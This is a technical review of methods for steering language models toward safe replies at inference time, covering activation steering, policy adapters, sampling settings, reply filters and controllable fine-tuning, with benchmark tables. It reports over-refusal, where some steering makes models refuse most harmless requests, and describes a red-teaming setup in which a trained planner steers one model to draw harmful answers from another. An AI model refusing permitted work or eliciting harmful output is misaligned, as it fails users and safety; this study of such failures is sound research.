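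The logs are easy to read, but the feature labels don't reliably match what the features do. A feature labelled "emotional relationships" helped the model solve problems about speed, and one labelled "mathematical notation" led to errors in some arithmetic. Wen and colleagues' intention 0 showed a similar mismatch.

All these results come from single prompts, and the safety tests stopped after 32 tokens, or roughly two sentences. Some steered replies in the value-function experiments began with a refusal and became unsafe later, which such a short test could miss.

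### A map that leaves harmless prompts alone

A steering vector is a simpler way to make a model refuse requests, and it doesn't require reinforcement learning. Researchers average the model's activations on requests it refuses, then subtract the average on requests it answers. Adding the difference, r, to the model's activations makes the model more likely to refuse, even when a request is harmless.

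Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the fixed vector with a learned map, a matrix Δ that computes a different vector for each activation h:

h′ = h + λ × Δh

Here λ is the steering strength. The researchers wanted Δh to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to r for harmful ones.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the second was always 0 for harmless prompts, as in (2, 0) and (5, 0), and 2 for harmful ones, as in (3, 2). A map that adds r times half the second number would leave the harmless activations unchanged and add exactly r to the harmful ones. It would add a quarter of r to the activation of a borderline prompt at (4, 0.5).

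Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and harmless prompts use every direction at least slightly. Sheng and colleagues therefore found the directions that harmless activations use least and treated them as a null space, the set of directions that those activations don't use at all. They restricted the map to these directions and chose its entries to best turn harmful activations into r, penalizing large entries to prevent overfitting. This is a least-squares problem, which a formula solves in one step.

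They tested the map on seven kinds of jailbreak, built from 100 harmful questions, and on the harmless questions in XSTest. GPT-4o judged the replies to the jailbreaks. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Jailbreaks resisted, no steering | Fixed vector | AlphaSteer | Harmless answered, no steering | Fixed vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 100.0 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 4.0 | 91.2 |
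| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.6 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 71.6 | 95.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 82.0 | 6.0 | 79.2 |

The fixed vector stopped almost every attack but made two of the models nearly useless. The learned map kept most of the protection, and the share of harmless questions answered fell by less than 3 points. On general requests, a judge preferred replies steered by the map to the unsteered model's replies in about 48% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. Scores on two mathematics tests changed by no more than 3 points.

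CAST, an earlier method that adds a refusal vector when an activation looks harmful enough, scored zero on both mathematics tests with all three models. Sheng and colleagues think its rules misclassified the problems as harmful requests. A learned map adds only a little of that vector when a prompt looks slightly suspicious, so the same mistake affects the answer less.

The protection for harmless prompts depends on the prompts used to build the map. Harmless questions of a very different kind may produce activations in directions that the researchers treated as unused, and the map will then steer those activations. Conversations could also cause this problem, but the tests used only single prompts. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know how well the method works on larger models or on models trained to reason at length.

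### Several harms in one prompt

AlphaSteer did less well when another team tested it on different requests. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, used harmful instructions from BeaverTails, with 200 examples in each of seven categories such as privacy, self-harm and violence. AlphaSteer raised the share of attempts that Llama 3.1 8B resisted from 72.4% to 77.1%, while a fixed steering vector raised it to 87.1%. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the two papers used different judges and prompts, and AlphaSteer may depend heavily on the harmful examples used to fit its map. But they show that a high score on one set of attacks may not carry over to other harmful requests.

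The new paper's own method, CAM-Steer, addresses prompts that combine several harms, such as a request to steal personal data for use in a fraud. For each category of harm, Wang and colleagues average the activations of safe examples and of unsafe ones. The program compares a new prompt's activation with both averages to give the prompt a risk score between 0 and 1 in each category. It then combines the categories' safety directions, weighting each by its score.

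CAM-Steer rotates the activation towards the combined direction instead of adding a vector, so the activation keeps its length. Every category has a maximum angle, and the program computes the actual angle as

angle = highest risk score × weighted average of the maximum angles

If a prompt scores 0.8 for privacy, which has a maximum angle of 20°, and 0.4 for financial crime, which has a maximum of 35°, the weighted average angle is (0.8 × 20 + 0.4 × 35) / 1.2 = 25°. The program then rotates the activation by 0.8 × 25 = 20°. If every score is zero, it leaves the activation unchanged. The program rotates the activation only once, at the last token of the prompt, and the model writes its reply without further steering, so the method adds no measurable delay.

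On Llama 3.1 8B, CAM-Steer resisted 92.7% of the BeaverTails requests, the best result of any method tested. Most of the gain from 72.4% did not depend on separate categories, since a version with a single risk detector and a single direction reached 87.9%. The rotation seems to matter more, since the score was 83.6% when the researchers added a vector instead.

The researchers reported results for Qwen3-8B on 628 prompts that each combined two to five harms. The model resisted 83.3% of them without steering and 88.9% with CAM-Steer. It resisted 87.3% with SafeSteer, an older method that the researchers supplied with the correct harm categories. The difference between the two methods is about ten prompts, which could be chance. But CAM-Steer has to estimate the categories itself, so matching a method that is given them is a good result.

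In one example, a user asked about suicide with a firearm. Two of the other methods opened with crisis support but then gave dangerous details about the weapon. CAM-Steer offered support without those details. A controller that treats such a prompt only as a self-harm problem can produce a caring reply that still contains dangerous information.

CAM-Steer reduced helpfulness only slightly. Across six tests of ordinary abilities, the program steered none of the prompts on Qwen, 3.8% on Llama and 16.2% on Gemma, mostly with small rotations, and average performance was largely preserved. The fixed vector had scored fairly well on safety, but Llama scored only 85.0% on the harmless XSTest questions with it, compared with 96.0% with CAM-Steer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still refuse harmless requests and miss unfamiliar kinds of harm. It also uses only the prompt, so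 it cannot react if the reply goes wrong later.

### Choosing when to steer

Steering at every token avoids that weakness, but it can damage the writing. Each push moves the activations away from the patterns that occurred in training, and the effects build up over a long reply. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues confirmed in *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) that text becomes less fluent as this steering gets stronger. Many tokens don't need steering, because they already fit the desired behaviour.

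They therefore gave each method a budget, the share of tokens that it may steer, and kept the direction and strength of the steering the same, so that the methods differed only in which tokens they steered. Their simpler method, CFP, measures how well each token's activation fits the desired behaviour and steers the tokens that fit worst. It can't distinguish an isolated poor fit from part of a longer drift because it keeps no record of earlier tokens.

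CLABS, the other method, adds a memory. It works like a thermostat that responds both to the present temperature and to how long the room has been cold. If e is the current shortfall from the target and m is a running average of recent shortfalls, the program steers the token with probability

p = p₀ + k₁ × e + k₂ × m

where p₀ is a base rate and k₁ and k₂ set the strength of each response. After each token, m moves part of the way towards the latest e. Suppose p₀ is 0.2, k₁ is 0.1 and k₂ is 0.2, and m always moves halfway. If the text has been on target and then falls short by 1, m becomes 0.5 and the probability is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.40. If the next token is back on target, the probability drops to 0.25. If the shortfall continues, the probability rises to 0.45 and then to 0.475.

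A controller that reacts to its own effects can overshoot and swing back and forth. Eshraghi and colleagues worked out which settings prevent this, assuming that each steered token improves the next token's fit by a fixed average amount. They also proved that a stronger memory term brings the text closer to the target, but not all the way. However, the proof keeps the base rate p₀ fixed, so a stronger memory term also leads the program to steer more tokens. Under the same assumption, the average fit over a long text depends only on the share of tokens steered. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a better average from CLABS at an equal budget, only perhaps a steadier one, and any further advantage must come from effects the model leaves out.

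In experiments on two models and three kinds of behaviour, both methods changed the text more than other ways of using the same budget, and CLABS did best when the budget was small. The two methods also preserved fluency and variety best among the budgeted methods. When the goal was to reduce toxicity, two judges compared how well the steered and unsteered models followed instructions. These two were the only budgeted methods whose output the judges preferred to the unsteered model's at every budget. Choosing the right tokens can apparently reduce the drawbacks of steering considerably, though toxicity is only one part of safety.

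The researchers contrast CLABS with PID Steering, which also uses feedback but adjusts the steering strength at every token and carries its memory from layer to layer. An operator could combine the two, using CLABS to determine when to steer and PID Steering to set the strength. Neither tracks a whole conversation. CLABS resets its memory to zero at the start of each text it generates, so in a chat it would lose track of drift that had built up over earlier replies. The planner in Dialogue Action Tokens, by contrast, reads the entire conversation before every turn.

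## How do sampling and exploration settings change what a controller learns and how it scores?

Sampling settings can change a score by more than a trained controller does. In one experiment in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, GPT-2 XL continued news articles, and the researchers scored how closely its texts as a group resembled human writing, using MAUVE, a measure that runs from 0 to 100. The model scored 15.3 when it always chose the most likely token and 56.4 with top-p sampling at p = 0.95. With a trained adapter, it scored 84.2. The adapter's gain is therefore about 28 points over top-p sampling and about 69 over always choosing the most likely token.

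Exploration settings determine which actions a controller tries during training, and a controller can't learn to prefer an action it has never tried.

### Where the randomness comes from

Randomness can enter through the base model's text and the controller's actions during training, and through the base model's text at evaluation. Four of the controllers described earlier handle these three sources differently.

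| Controller | Text in training | Controller's actions in training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy adapter for dialogue, IPA | Drawn from the combined model | No separate randomness | Temperature 1, top-p 0.6 |
| Planner, Li and colleagues | Temperature 0 | Noise from N(0, 0.25) added to 64 numbers | Temperature 0.7, no noise |
| Feature selector, Cho and colleagues | Temperature 0 | Feature drawn from the policy's probabilities | Temperature 0, most probable feature |
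| Prompt controller, Orme and colleagues | Not listed with the training settings | Random strategy in a share of steps that falls to 10% | Strategy with the highest estimate |

A policy adapter needs no extra noise because its actions are tokens, so sampling varied text already tries varied actions. In Quark, the best bin's label directs this search towards replies that the model associates with a high reward, which Lu and colleagues consider the most promising to explore. But Quark then rarely tries a kind of reply that has scored badly so far, even if a better version of it would score well. If Quark always picked the most likely token, it would generate only one reply per prompt in each round and learn little about which of several replies to the same prompt is best.

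The planner in *Dialogue Action Tokens* outputs an action of 64 numbers, from which the frozen model writes a whole message. If both the action and the wording were random, a high score could come from a good action or a lucky choice of words. Li and colleagues therefore set the temperature to 0 while collecting data and varied only the action, by adding normally distributed noise centred on zero.

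Setting the temperature to 0 can reduce the data needed to compare two actions. Suppose their average rewards differ by 0.3 points, and random wording gives conversation scores a standard deviation of 0.7. The expected difference is then twice its standard error after about 44 conversations per action. If a temperature of 0 halves the standard deviation, about 11 per action are enough.

However, the planner then learns only what follows from the base model's most likely wording. Li and colleagues evaluated it at a temperature of 0.7, the convention on the Sotopia test, so the base model often used other wording. The planner still improved the scores. They don't report results for a planner trained at 0.7, so we can't tell how much the mismatch lowered the scores.

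Cho and colleagues used a temperature of 0 throughout for a different reason. Their policy network picks a feature before the program chooses the next token, and a temperature of 0 removes the randomness from that token choice. During training, the program still samples the feature from the policy's probabilities, because PPO needs random samples to get an unbiased estimate of how to change those probabilities. At evaluation, it takes the most probable feature, which makes the results reproducible.

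The evaluated controller can therefore behave differently from the one in training. If the policy gives three features probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and amplifying them leads the model to refuse 50%, 60% and 70% of harmful requests respectively, the average refusal rate in training is 58.5%. At evaluation, the program always picks the first feature, which is the most probable, and the refusal rate is 50%. Longer training should correct this by moving probability to the better features.

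Orme and colleagues used the ε-greedy rule. With probability ε, the controller picks one of its 11 prompt-rewriting strategies at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest estimated reward. ε falls linearly to 0.1 over the first 2.5 million of 5 million training steps, then stays there. They wanted the controller to try enough combinations of situation and strategy before it relied on its estimates. If ε starts at 1, as is usual, about 1.6 million of the 5 million choices are random.

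The controller learns from a store of its latest 100,000 steps, so most of that early exploration is no longer in the store by the end. Once ε has reached 0.1, about 10,000 of the stored steps are random choices. That is roughly 900 for each strategy, or about 75 for each strategy in each of the 12 categories of harm.

The current value of ε is also one of the controller's 36 inputs. Because ε never fell below 0.1 during training, the network's estimates could be unreliable if an operator sets this input to zero to reflect that the trained controller makes no random choices.

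### How much exploration is enough?

Actions that contain more numbers are harder to explore. If 0.25 is the variance of the planner's noise, as the notation usually means, the noise typically moves each of the 64 numbers by about 0.5 and the whole action by √(64 × 0.25) = 4. Only 1/64 of the squared movement lies along any one direction. If just a few directions improve the conversation, most of the noise goes into the others.

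Li and colleagues varied these settings in their other experiment, where a steered model tries to draw harmful answers out of another model. Using a single scenario and actions of 128 numbers, they found that even 80,000 actions did not fully explore the possibilities, so more data would probably have helped. Adding prefix tokens or more numbers per action brought diminishing returns. They call these results preliminary because the settings interact. A larger action space may look unhelpful only because they collected too little data to explore it.

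They collected 120,000 conversations for the main version of that experiment but only 10,000, or 30,000 actions, for Sotopia. The reported gain on Sotopia may therefore understate what the planner can do, although one scenario of a different task is too little evidence to be confident of that.

Exploration also fails if every attempt gets the same reward. When the judge in the harmful-answers experiment gave only a yes or a no, nearly all early attempts scored zero, and the planner had nothing to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Li and colleagues replaced the verdict with

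r = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/10))

where d is the judge's logit for "Yes" minus its logit for "No". An attempt with d = −20 now earns 0.12 and one with d = −40 earns 0.02, although both still count as failures. (They call the 10 a temperature too, but it softens the reward and has no effect on how the model writes.) A safety controller would face the same problem with a base model that answers a certain request unsafely every time.

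Another approach is to restrict the choice at first, as Cho and colleagues did by masking most features at the start of each reply. When they also applied the mask to a controller that picks features at random, the share of HarmBench requests that the model refused rose from 45.4% to 47.0%, and the score for ambiguous questions on the BBQ bias test rose from 58.4% to 60.2%. The BBQ gain only brought random steering back to the score without steering, so the mask seems to have prevented damage there without adding benefit.

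For Quark, researchers must also decide how often to collect new replies. The IPA paper gives a "frequency of exploration" of 15 for the safety adapter and 25 for the faithfulness adapter, without a unit. These may be the numbers of sampling rounds, which would fit Quark's long training phases. If so, the program drew new replies every 1,000 steps for safety and every 500 for faithfulness. Frequent rounds keep the pool of replies close to what the current model writes, but generating the replies takes time.

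The researchers chose these values by searching between 10 and 30 for safety and between 15 and 30 for faithfulness. They also searched over training length and chose 15,000 steps for safety. That was the highest number they tried, so longer training might have raised the safety score further. They don't report scores for the settings they rejected.

### KL weight and reward bins

The KL weight β determines how much of the reference model survives training. With Quark, the amount is easy to work out if training succeeds perfectly. At some point in a reply, let d(x) be the share of the best bin's replies that continue with token x, and p₀(x) the reference model's probability for that token. Quark looks for the probabilities p(x) that maximise

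Σ d(x) ln p(x) − β Σ p₀(x) ln( p₀(x) / p(x) )

Part of the second sum doesn't depend on p. Dropping it leaves

Σ [ d(x) + β p₀(x) ] ln p(x)

A sum of this form is highest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights in the square brackets. Those weights add up to 1 + β, so

p(x) = ( d(x) + β p₀(x) ) / (1 + β)

The trained model is a blend of the best replies and the reference model, and β sets the reference model's share. The IPA researchers searched for β between 0 and 0.3. They chose 0.1 for both dialogue tasks (a 9% share), 0.05 for reducing toxicity (5%) and 0.01 for the keyword task (1%). At a β of 0.3, the share would be 23%.

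A higher KL weight (β) preserves more of the base model's fluency, but also more of its unwanted behavior. In the pharmacy example, the base model opens with "Yes" 60% of the time, "Maybe" 30% and "Ask" 10%. If the best bin's replies open with "Maybe" 20% of the time and "Ask" 80%, the trained model still opens with "Yes" 5% of the time when β is 0.1 and 14% when β is 0.3.

The evaluation's sampling settings determine whether the difference is visible. "Ask" has a probability of 74% with the lower β and 64% with the higher one. The IPA dialogue tests use top-p sampling at 0.6, which keeps only "Ask" in both cases, so the two models would open every reply identically. At a top-p of 1, one model would give the dangerous answer more than twice as often as the other.

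The number of reward bins limits how far Quark can move in one round. With K equal bins, a reply drawn from the pool has a 1/K chance of being in the best one. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on the best bin's label can therefore multiply any reply's probability by at most K, and the KL divergence from the pool can't exceed ln K. Those limits are 5 and 1.61 with five bins, and 10 and 2.30 with ten. More bins should raise the reward faster but move the text further from the original.

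Using more bins also leaves fewer examples in each. Lu and colleagues used 85,000 training prompts to reduce toxicity, so a pool with one reply per prompt would put 17,000 replies in each of five bins or 8,500 in each of ten. Being too selective can do harm. When they trained on the best bin alone, the model's replies became less varied.

### Steering before or after top-p

With a policy adapter, the program has to combine two sets of probabilities and also apply temperature and top-p, and the order of these steps affects the result. In the pharmacy example, the adapter's probabilities are 0.2 for "Yes", 0.3 for "Maybe" and 0.5 for "Ask".

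| Method | Yes | Maybe | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply only | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Multiply, then top-p 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Top-p 0.9 on the base model, then multiply | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Multiply, then temperature 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 on the base model, then multiply | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 0.5 on the adapter, then multiply | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

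In the base model, "Yes" and "Maybe" add up to 0.9. If the program applies top-p to the base model first, it removes "Ask", and no adapter can bring the word back because the adapter's probability for it is multiplied by zero. If the program multiplies first, "Yes" and "Maybe" add up to only 0.81, so top-p keeps all three words.

IPA multiplies the base model's token probabilities by the adapter's before discarding unlikely tokens. Discarding them first stops the adapter from promoting a word that is implausible under the base model, but it can also remove safe openings, which often have low probability under an unsafe base model. An operator may have to discard first, for example if a provider returns probabilities only for the few most likely tokens.

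Temperature has a similar effect. Lowering it for the base model alone weakens the steering, and lowering it for the adapter alone strengthens it. In the table, an adapter temperature of 0.5 raises "Ask" from 0.19 to 0.33. Two teams using the same adapter could both report a temperature of 0.5 and get quite different replies, depending on where they applied it.

### The typical reply and the worst of 25

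An unsafe reply that appears once in fifty attempts is easy to miss. The toxicity experiments in the IPA paper therefore drew 25 continuations of each prompt and counted how many prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. If each continuation independently has a 2% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one of 25 is unsafe is

1 − 0.98²⁵ = 0.397

or about 40%. This is a sensible measure for a chatbot that thousands of people will use, but a reader who takes the 40% for the share of unsafe replies will think the model twenty times worse than it is.

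We also can't convert between the share of prompts that led to toxic text and the share of continuations that were toxic. Unsteered GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of prompts. If all prompts were equally likely to produce toxic text, about 2.9% of its continuations would be toxic. If half the prompts produced toxic text every time and the rest never did, the figure would be about 50%. For the model with the adapter, where 3.1% of prompts led to toxic text, between about 0.1% and 3.1% of continuations could be toxic.

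The paper also reports the toxicity score of the worst of each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. It fell from 0.527 to 0.138 with the adapter. This score depends on how much the continuations vary as well as on how toxic they usually are. For instance, if toxicity scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the worst of 25 averages about 0.30. Halving the standard deviation lowers that to about 0.20, although the typical continuation is just as toxic. A controller can therefore improve its score by making replies more uniform.

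Temperature affects the two kinds of score differently. In a hypothetical test with two prompts, the first word of each reply decides whether it is safe. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the unsafe word 70% of the time for one prompt and 30% for the other.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, prompt A | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| Unsafe replies, prompt B | 30% | 16% | 0% |
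| Unsafe replies, average | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Prompts with an unsafe reply in 25 | 100% | 99% | 50% |

Lower temperatures make the model more consistent, whether its replies are good or bad. As the temperature falls, the average score stays at 50% while the worst-of-25 score halves. At a temperature of 0, the model gives the same reply all 25 times, so the extra samples add no information.

This may be one reason why Fan and colleagues (2026, on hallucination) and Sun and colleagues (2021, on Blenderbot's safety) found that sampling settings had little effect on average scores. Faithfulness to a supplied text may be more sensitive to these settings, since Yang, Si and Lin (2025) got more faithful replies by always choosing the most likely token. When a model is given the source, it probably ranks the supported word first in most cases, so random draws can only introduce errors. When it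 has to answer a hard question from memory, its first choice is often wrong too.

None of these results come from models with trained controllers, on which sampling settings can have a larger effect. If a controller lowers the probability of an unsafe word from 55% to 45%, the share of unsafe replies falls by 10 points at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, the share falls from 100% to zero. But if the controller lowers the probability from 70% to 55%, a larger improvement, the share at a temperature of 0 stays at 100%.

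A low top-p has a similar effect. If only two words are possible, a top-p of 0.6 removes the less likely one once the other reaches 60%, so an unsafe word at 45% can still appear but one at 39% can't. The IPA paper uses 0.6 for the two dialogue tasks and 0.9 for its other experiments. It doesn't explain the difference or describe how Blenderbot was sampled without the adapter. Some of the gains in safety and faithfulness may therefore depend on this setting, and testing the same adapter at a top-p of 0.9 would show how much.

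### Controllers that learn the settings

A controller can choose the temperature and top-p for each token instead of keeping them fixed. In *Test-Time Adaptive Decoding Policy via Learning for Self-Improving Generation*, Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to do this for two frozen models, Granite 3.3 with 2 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion. They tested it on summaries of book chapters, scientific articles and how-to guides, not on dialogue.

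Before each token, the network receives the model's averaged internal activations, its 50 highest logits, the length of the text so far and the entropy of the next-token distribution. It outputs a temperature between 0.2 and 1.2 and a top-p between 0.8 and 1. The researchers trained it with PPO on 100 prompts per run. Half the reward's weight was on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the output in the same order. The reward also rose for a suitable length and important words from the source, and fell for repetition and unfinished sentences.

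During training, the controller draws both settings at random from a normal distribution. To keep this distribution from narrowing too early, the researchers added a bonus of 0.01 times its entropy. Halving the standard deviation of both settings lowers the entropy by 2 × ln 2 = 1.39, which reduces the bonus by 0.014. With a weight of 0.1, the reduction would be 0.14, more than the controller's gain over greedy decoding in every test. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty that keeps the policy near a uniform distribution, whereas the usual KL penalty in dialogue keeps it near a model that already writes well.

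The table shows the average reward for greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely token), a fixed temperature of 0.3, and the learned settings. The last column shows how the reward changed from the first check to the last during training.

| Model and dataset | Greedy | Temperature 0.3 | Learned | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, how-to guides | 0.333 | 0.369 | 0.390 | +23% |
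| Granite, articles | 0.220 | 0.275 | 0.353 | −4% |
| Granite, book chapters | 0.147 | 0.212 | 0.277 | +22% |
| Qwen, how-to guides | 0.114 | 0.140 | 0.204 | −44% |
| Qwen, articles | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.226 | +54% |
| Qwen, book chapters | 0.014 | 0.083 | 0.147 | +57% |

The learned settings beat both baselines, greedy decoding and a fixed temperature of 0.3, in every test, but learning may not explain all of the gain. The controller won even in the two of six runs where the reward fell during training, by 44% in one of them. An untrained network whose raw outputs are close to zero would set the temperature to 0.7 and top-p to 0.9, the middle of each range. Since a temperature of 0.3 was better than greedy decoding in all six tests, a fixed 0.7 might have been better still. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't test a fixed temperature above 0.3, so we can't separate the benefit of adapting from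 the benefit of a higher temperature.

The benefit of learned settings also depends on the reward. When Granite was trained on articles with ROUGE-L alone, the learned settings scored 0.169 and the fixed temperature 0.170. With terms for length and repetition added, the scores were 0.448 and 0.400. Only scores for the same reward are comparable, because the scales differ. Much of the improvement may therefore come from less repetition and from summaries ending at the right point, which more random sampling tends to achieve anyway.

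Such a controller could not make dialogue faithful by itself. The reward has no term for faithfulness, and a summary gets credit for using the source's important words even in a false statement. More fundamentally, these settings can't change the ranking of tokens, so the museum's assistant would still give "nine" a higher probability than the correct "ten". Even the best settings within the allowed ranges, a temperature of 1.2 and a top-p of 0.8, raise the probability of "ten" to only 30%, leaving 70% for "nine". The method would make more sense combined with an adapter that corrects the ranking. The learned settings could then be strict for an opening time and looser for a greeting.

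### What a study must report

Two scores are comparable only if the studies give the following details for the steered model and for every baseline:

- the temperature, the top-p, the maximum length of a reply, and whether the program applies these settings before or after steering;
- any other restriction on the output;
- the number of replies per prompt, and whether the score is an average or the worst of them;
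- the exploration method, the amount of training data and the weights of any KL or entropy terms;
- the number of separate training runs and how much their results differed;
- the judge, its version and the date of the scoring.

Restricting a model's output can produce nearly all of the gain seen with a controller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Cho and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B scored 51.5% without steering and 55.55% with their controller. When they restricted the unsteered model to answering A, B, C or D, it scored 55.19%, so the controller had mostly learned to answer in the right format. Few of the dialogue studies include an equivalent check.

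Repeated training runs matter because exploration is partly random. Orme and colleagues tried five values for the steepness of their reward without changing its balance between quality and safety. As the steepness rose from 1 to 15, the scores were 0.813, 0.716, 0.761, 0.833 and 0.751. A real effect of steepness would probably follow a smoother curve. If chance causes jumps of this size, a single run can't show that one setting is better than another, let alone that the controller's lead of 0.011 over the best fixed strategy is real. Li and colleagues averaged over four random seeds and Cho and colleagues over three, which is better than a single run but still leaves wide margins of error.

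When a scoring service can change without notice, its scores may depend on when they were collected. Lu and colleagues scored their texts with Perspective API between January and May 2022, and note that the results reflect the version Google was running then. The IPA paper, published a year later, compared its own adapter's scores with GPT-2 baselines taken from their results. If Google changed the service in between, part of the difference between the adapter and those baselines comes from the change in scoring.

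## When is a separate controller better than fine-tuning, prompting or filtering?

A separate controller makes most sense when an operator can't change the base model's weights and has already found that a good prompt and a filter on finished replies aren't enough. In direct comparisons, a prompt usually does at least as well as a controller once side effects are counted. But these comparisons mostly used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and few measured safety in conversation, so the results may not hold for stronger models that have had thorough safety training.

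The options differ in the access they require, in cost and in how easily an operator can withdraw them.

| Method | Access to the base model | Training | Extra cost per reply | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text only | None | A longer input | Delete the prompt |
| Filter | Text only | A classifier | Several candidate replies, and a wait until they are complete | Switch it off |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, or the provider's fine-tuning service | The model itself | None | Return to the saved weights |
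| Policy adapter or value function | Token probabilities, sometimes activations | A small model, with the base model running alongside | A second model running during generation | Remove it |
| Activation steering | Internal activations | From a simple average to a trained network | Usually very little | Remove it |

Some methods fall between these rows. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, trains small matrices that an operator can detach from the model almost as easily as a controller.

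Fine-tuning can also take little computing compared with a model's original training, which weakens one argument against it. Fine-tuning the largest LaMDA model took about 2,300 chip-hours. That is expensive for a small company, but only 0.16% of the 1.4 million chip-hours that Thoppilan and colleagues used for the model's original training.

### Discarding unsafe replies

LaMDA uses the same model to write replies and to filter them. Crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, some of them trying to provoke it, and other crowdworkers labelled its replies. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote out each labelled example as the conversation, the reply, the word "UNSAFE" and a 1 or a 0, and fine-tuned the model to predict the digit. The model has already processed the conversation and the reply, so rating the reply takes only a few extra tokens.

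When a user sends a message, the model writes several candidate replies. The program drops every candidate whose predicted safety is below a threshold and ranks the others by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the model's own estimate. Suppose "I don't know" gets 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 2.9, and an informative reply gets 0.85, 0.8 and 0.3, for a total of 3.65. Both pass the safety filter, but the program sends the informative one. The ranking therefore works against the bland replies that a safety filter alone would let through.

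With these changes, the share of safe replies from the largest model rose from 88.0% to 94.6%, so unsafe replies fell by more than half. This gain can't be credited to the filter alone, because the researchers also used their classifiers to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million and fine-tuned the model on them. They didn't test the two steps separately.

They didn't count refusals of harmless requests either. But on a separate set of ordinary conversations, the share of sensible replies rose from 80.2% to 92.8% and the share of specific ones from 49.8% to 77.1%, which would be unlikely if the model had become evasive.

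A filter can only choose among replies that the model writes. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of unsafe replies and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones. If 12% of a model's replies to a prompt are unsafe, only 2.8% of the replies that pass the filter are unsafe. If 99% are unsafe, 95% of those that pass are still unsafe, and drawing more candidates doesn't help. A controller that changes how the model writes can help with such a prompt. A stock refusal can also help, if a classifier recognises the prompt as dangerous before the model answers.

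Thoppilan and colleagues warn that most of their testers found common problems but not rare ones. A classifier trained on these conversations, or a controller trained with the same labels, may therefore miss unusual kinds of harm.

### Fine-tuning for adjustable safety

Fine-tuning can produce a model whose level of caution is adjustable. A question about how to make a potion might call for detailed steps if a scientist asks and a more guarded reply if a child does. In *Towards Safety and Helpfulness Balanced Responses via Controllable Large Language Models*, Tuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-chat to follow helpfulness and harmlessness levels given in its input, such as "[helpful=1][harmless=0.2]".

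The researchers created the training data without new human labels. The model wrote several replies to each prompt, and two reward models scored them for helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1. The researchers kept only prompts whose replies had reached several extremes of these scores, then rounded the scores to 0.2 or 1 and used them as the codes. Without this filter, the model could have learned to answer the prompt and ignore the code.

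They tried several training methods. ExMATE makes each reply more likely after its correct code and less likely after a false one. Their reinforcement-learning version uses PPO with the reward

r = 1 − (h − h*)² − (s − s*)²

where h and s are the reply's helpfulness and safety scores, and h* and s* are the levels requested. If the code asks for 1 on both and the reply scores 0.7 and 0.9, the reward is 1 − 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.90.

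The researchers then raised one requested level at a time and checked how often the corresponding score rose. The safety score rose in 88.9% of comparisons after reinforcement learning and 72.7% after ExMATE. It rose in 85.9% when they used no training and chose whichever of three replies came closest to the requested levels. Helpfulness was harder to control, and its score rose in between 62% and 65% of comparisons with all three methods.

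Prompting the untrained model worked no better than chance, at 48.1% for safety. This was a weak test of prompting, because the prompts were either the codes themselves or a short sentence asking for a reply that was or wasn't helpful and safe. A prompt that explained what a child should not hear might have done better.

An operator can change the levels for each request, so experts asking harmless questions need not be held to rules meant for children. But Tuan and colleagues didn't directly measure refusals of harmless requests. Their training also deliberately gives the model an unsafe setting. If users can type the code themselves, they may be able to turn the safety down. To remove that setting, the operator has to return to the old weights.

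### Fine-tuning for faithful reasoning

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions that require facts from several supplied documents. In some cases one necessary document was missing, and the correct answer was "I don't know". The reward was y₀ for a correct answer, −x₀ for a hallucinated one and zero for wrongly answering "I don't know", where x₀ and y₀ were the model's shares of correct and hallucinated answers before training.

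This sets how confident the model has to be before it pays to answer. If an answerable question has a probability p of a correct answer, answering beats declining when p × y₀ is greater than (1 − p) × x₀, or

p > x₀ / (x₀ + y₀)

Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 54.1% of the questions in one dataset correctly and hallucinated on 32.8%, which gives a threshold of 62%. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 59.2% correctly and hallucinated on 16.3%, which gives a threshold of 78%. The case for declining is therefore stronger for a model that rarely hallucinates.

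FaithRL also checks whether each reasoning step is supported by the marked evidence. Training makes only the supported steps more likely when the answer is good, and only the unsupported steps less likely when it is bad, so the model doesn't lose sound reasoning because of one later mistake.

The table shows percentages averaged over three datasets. The confidence threshold is a kind of filter that leaves the model unchanged but withholds its answers when its confidence is low. GRPO rewards only the final answer. Wrong refusals are what remains after subtracting the correct and hallucinated answers.

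| Method | Llama: correct | Llama: hallucinated | Llama: wrongly refused | Qwen: correct | Qwen: hallucinated | Qwen: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 62.3 | 30.4 | 7.3 | 67.8 | 16.2 | 16.0 |
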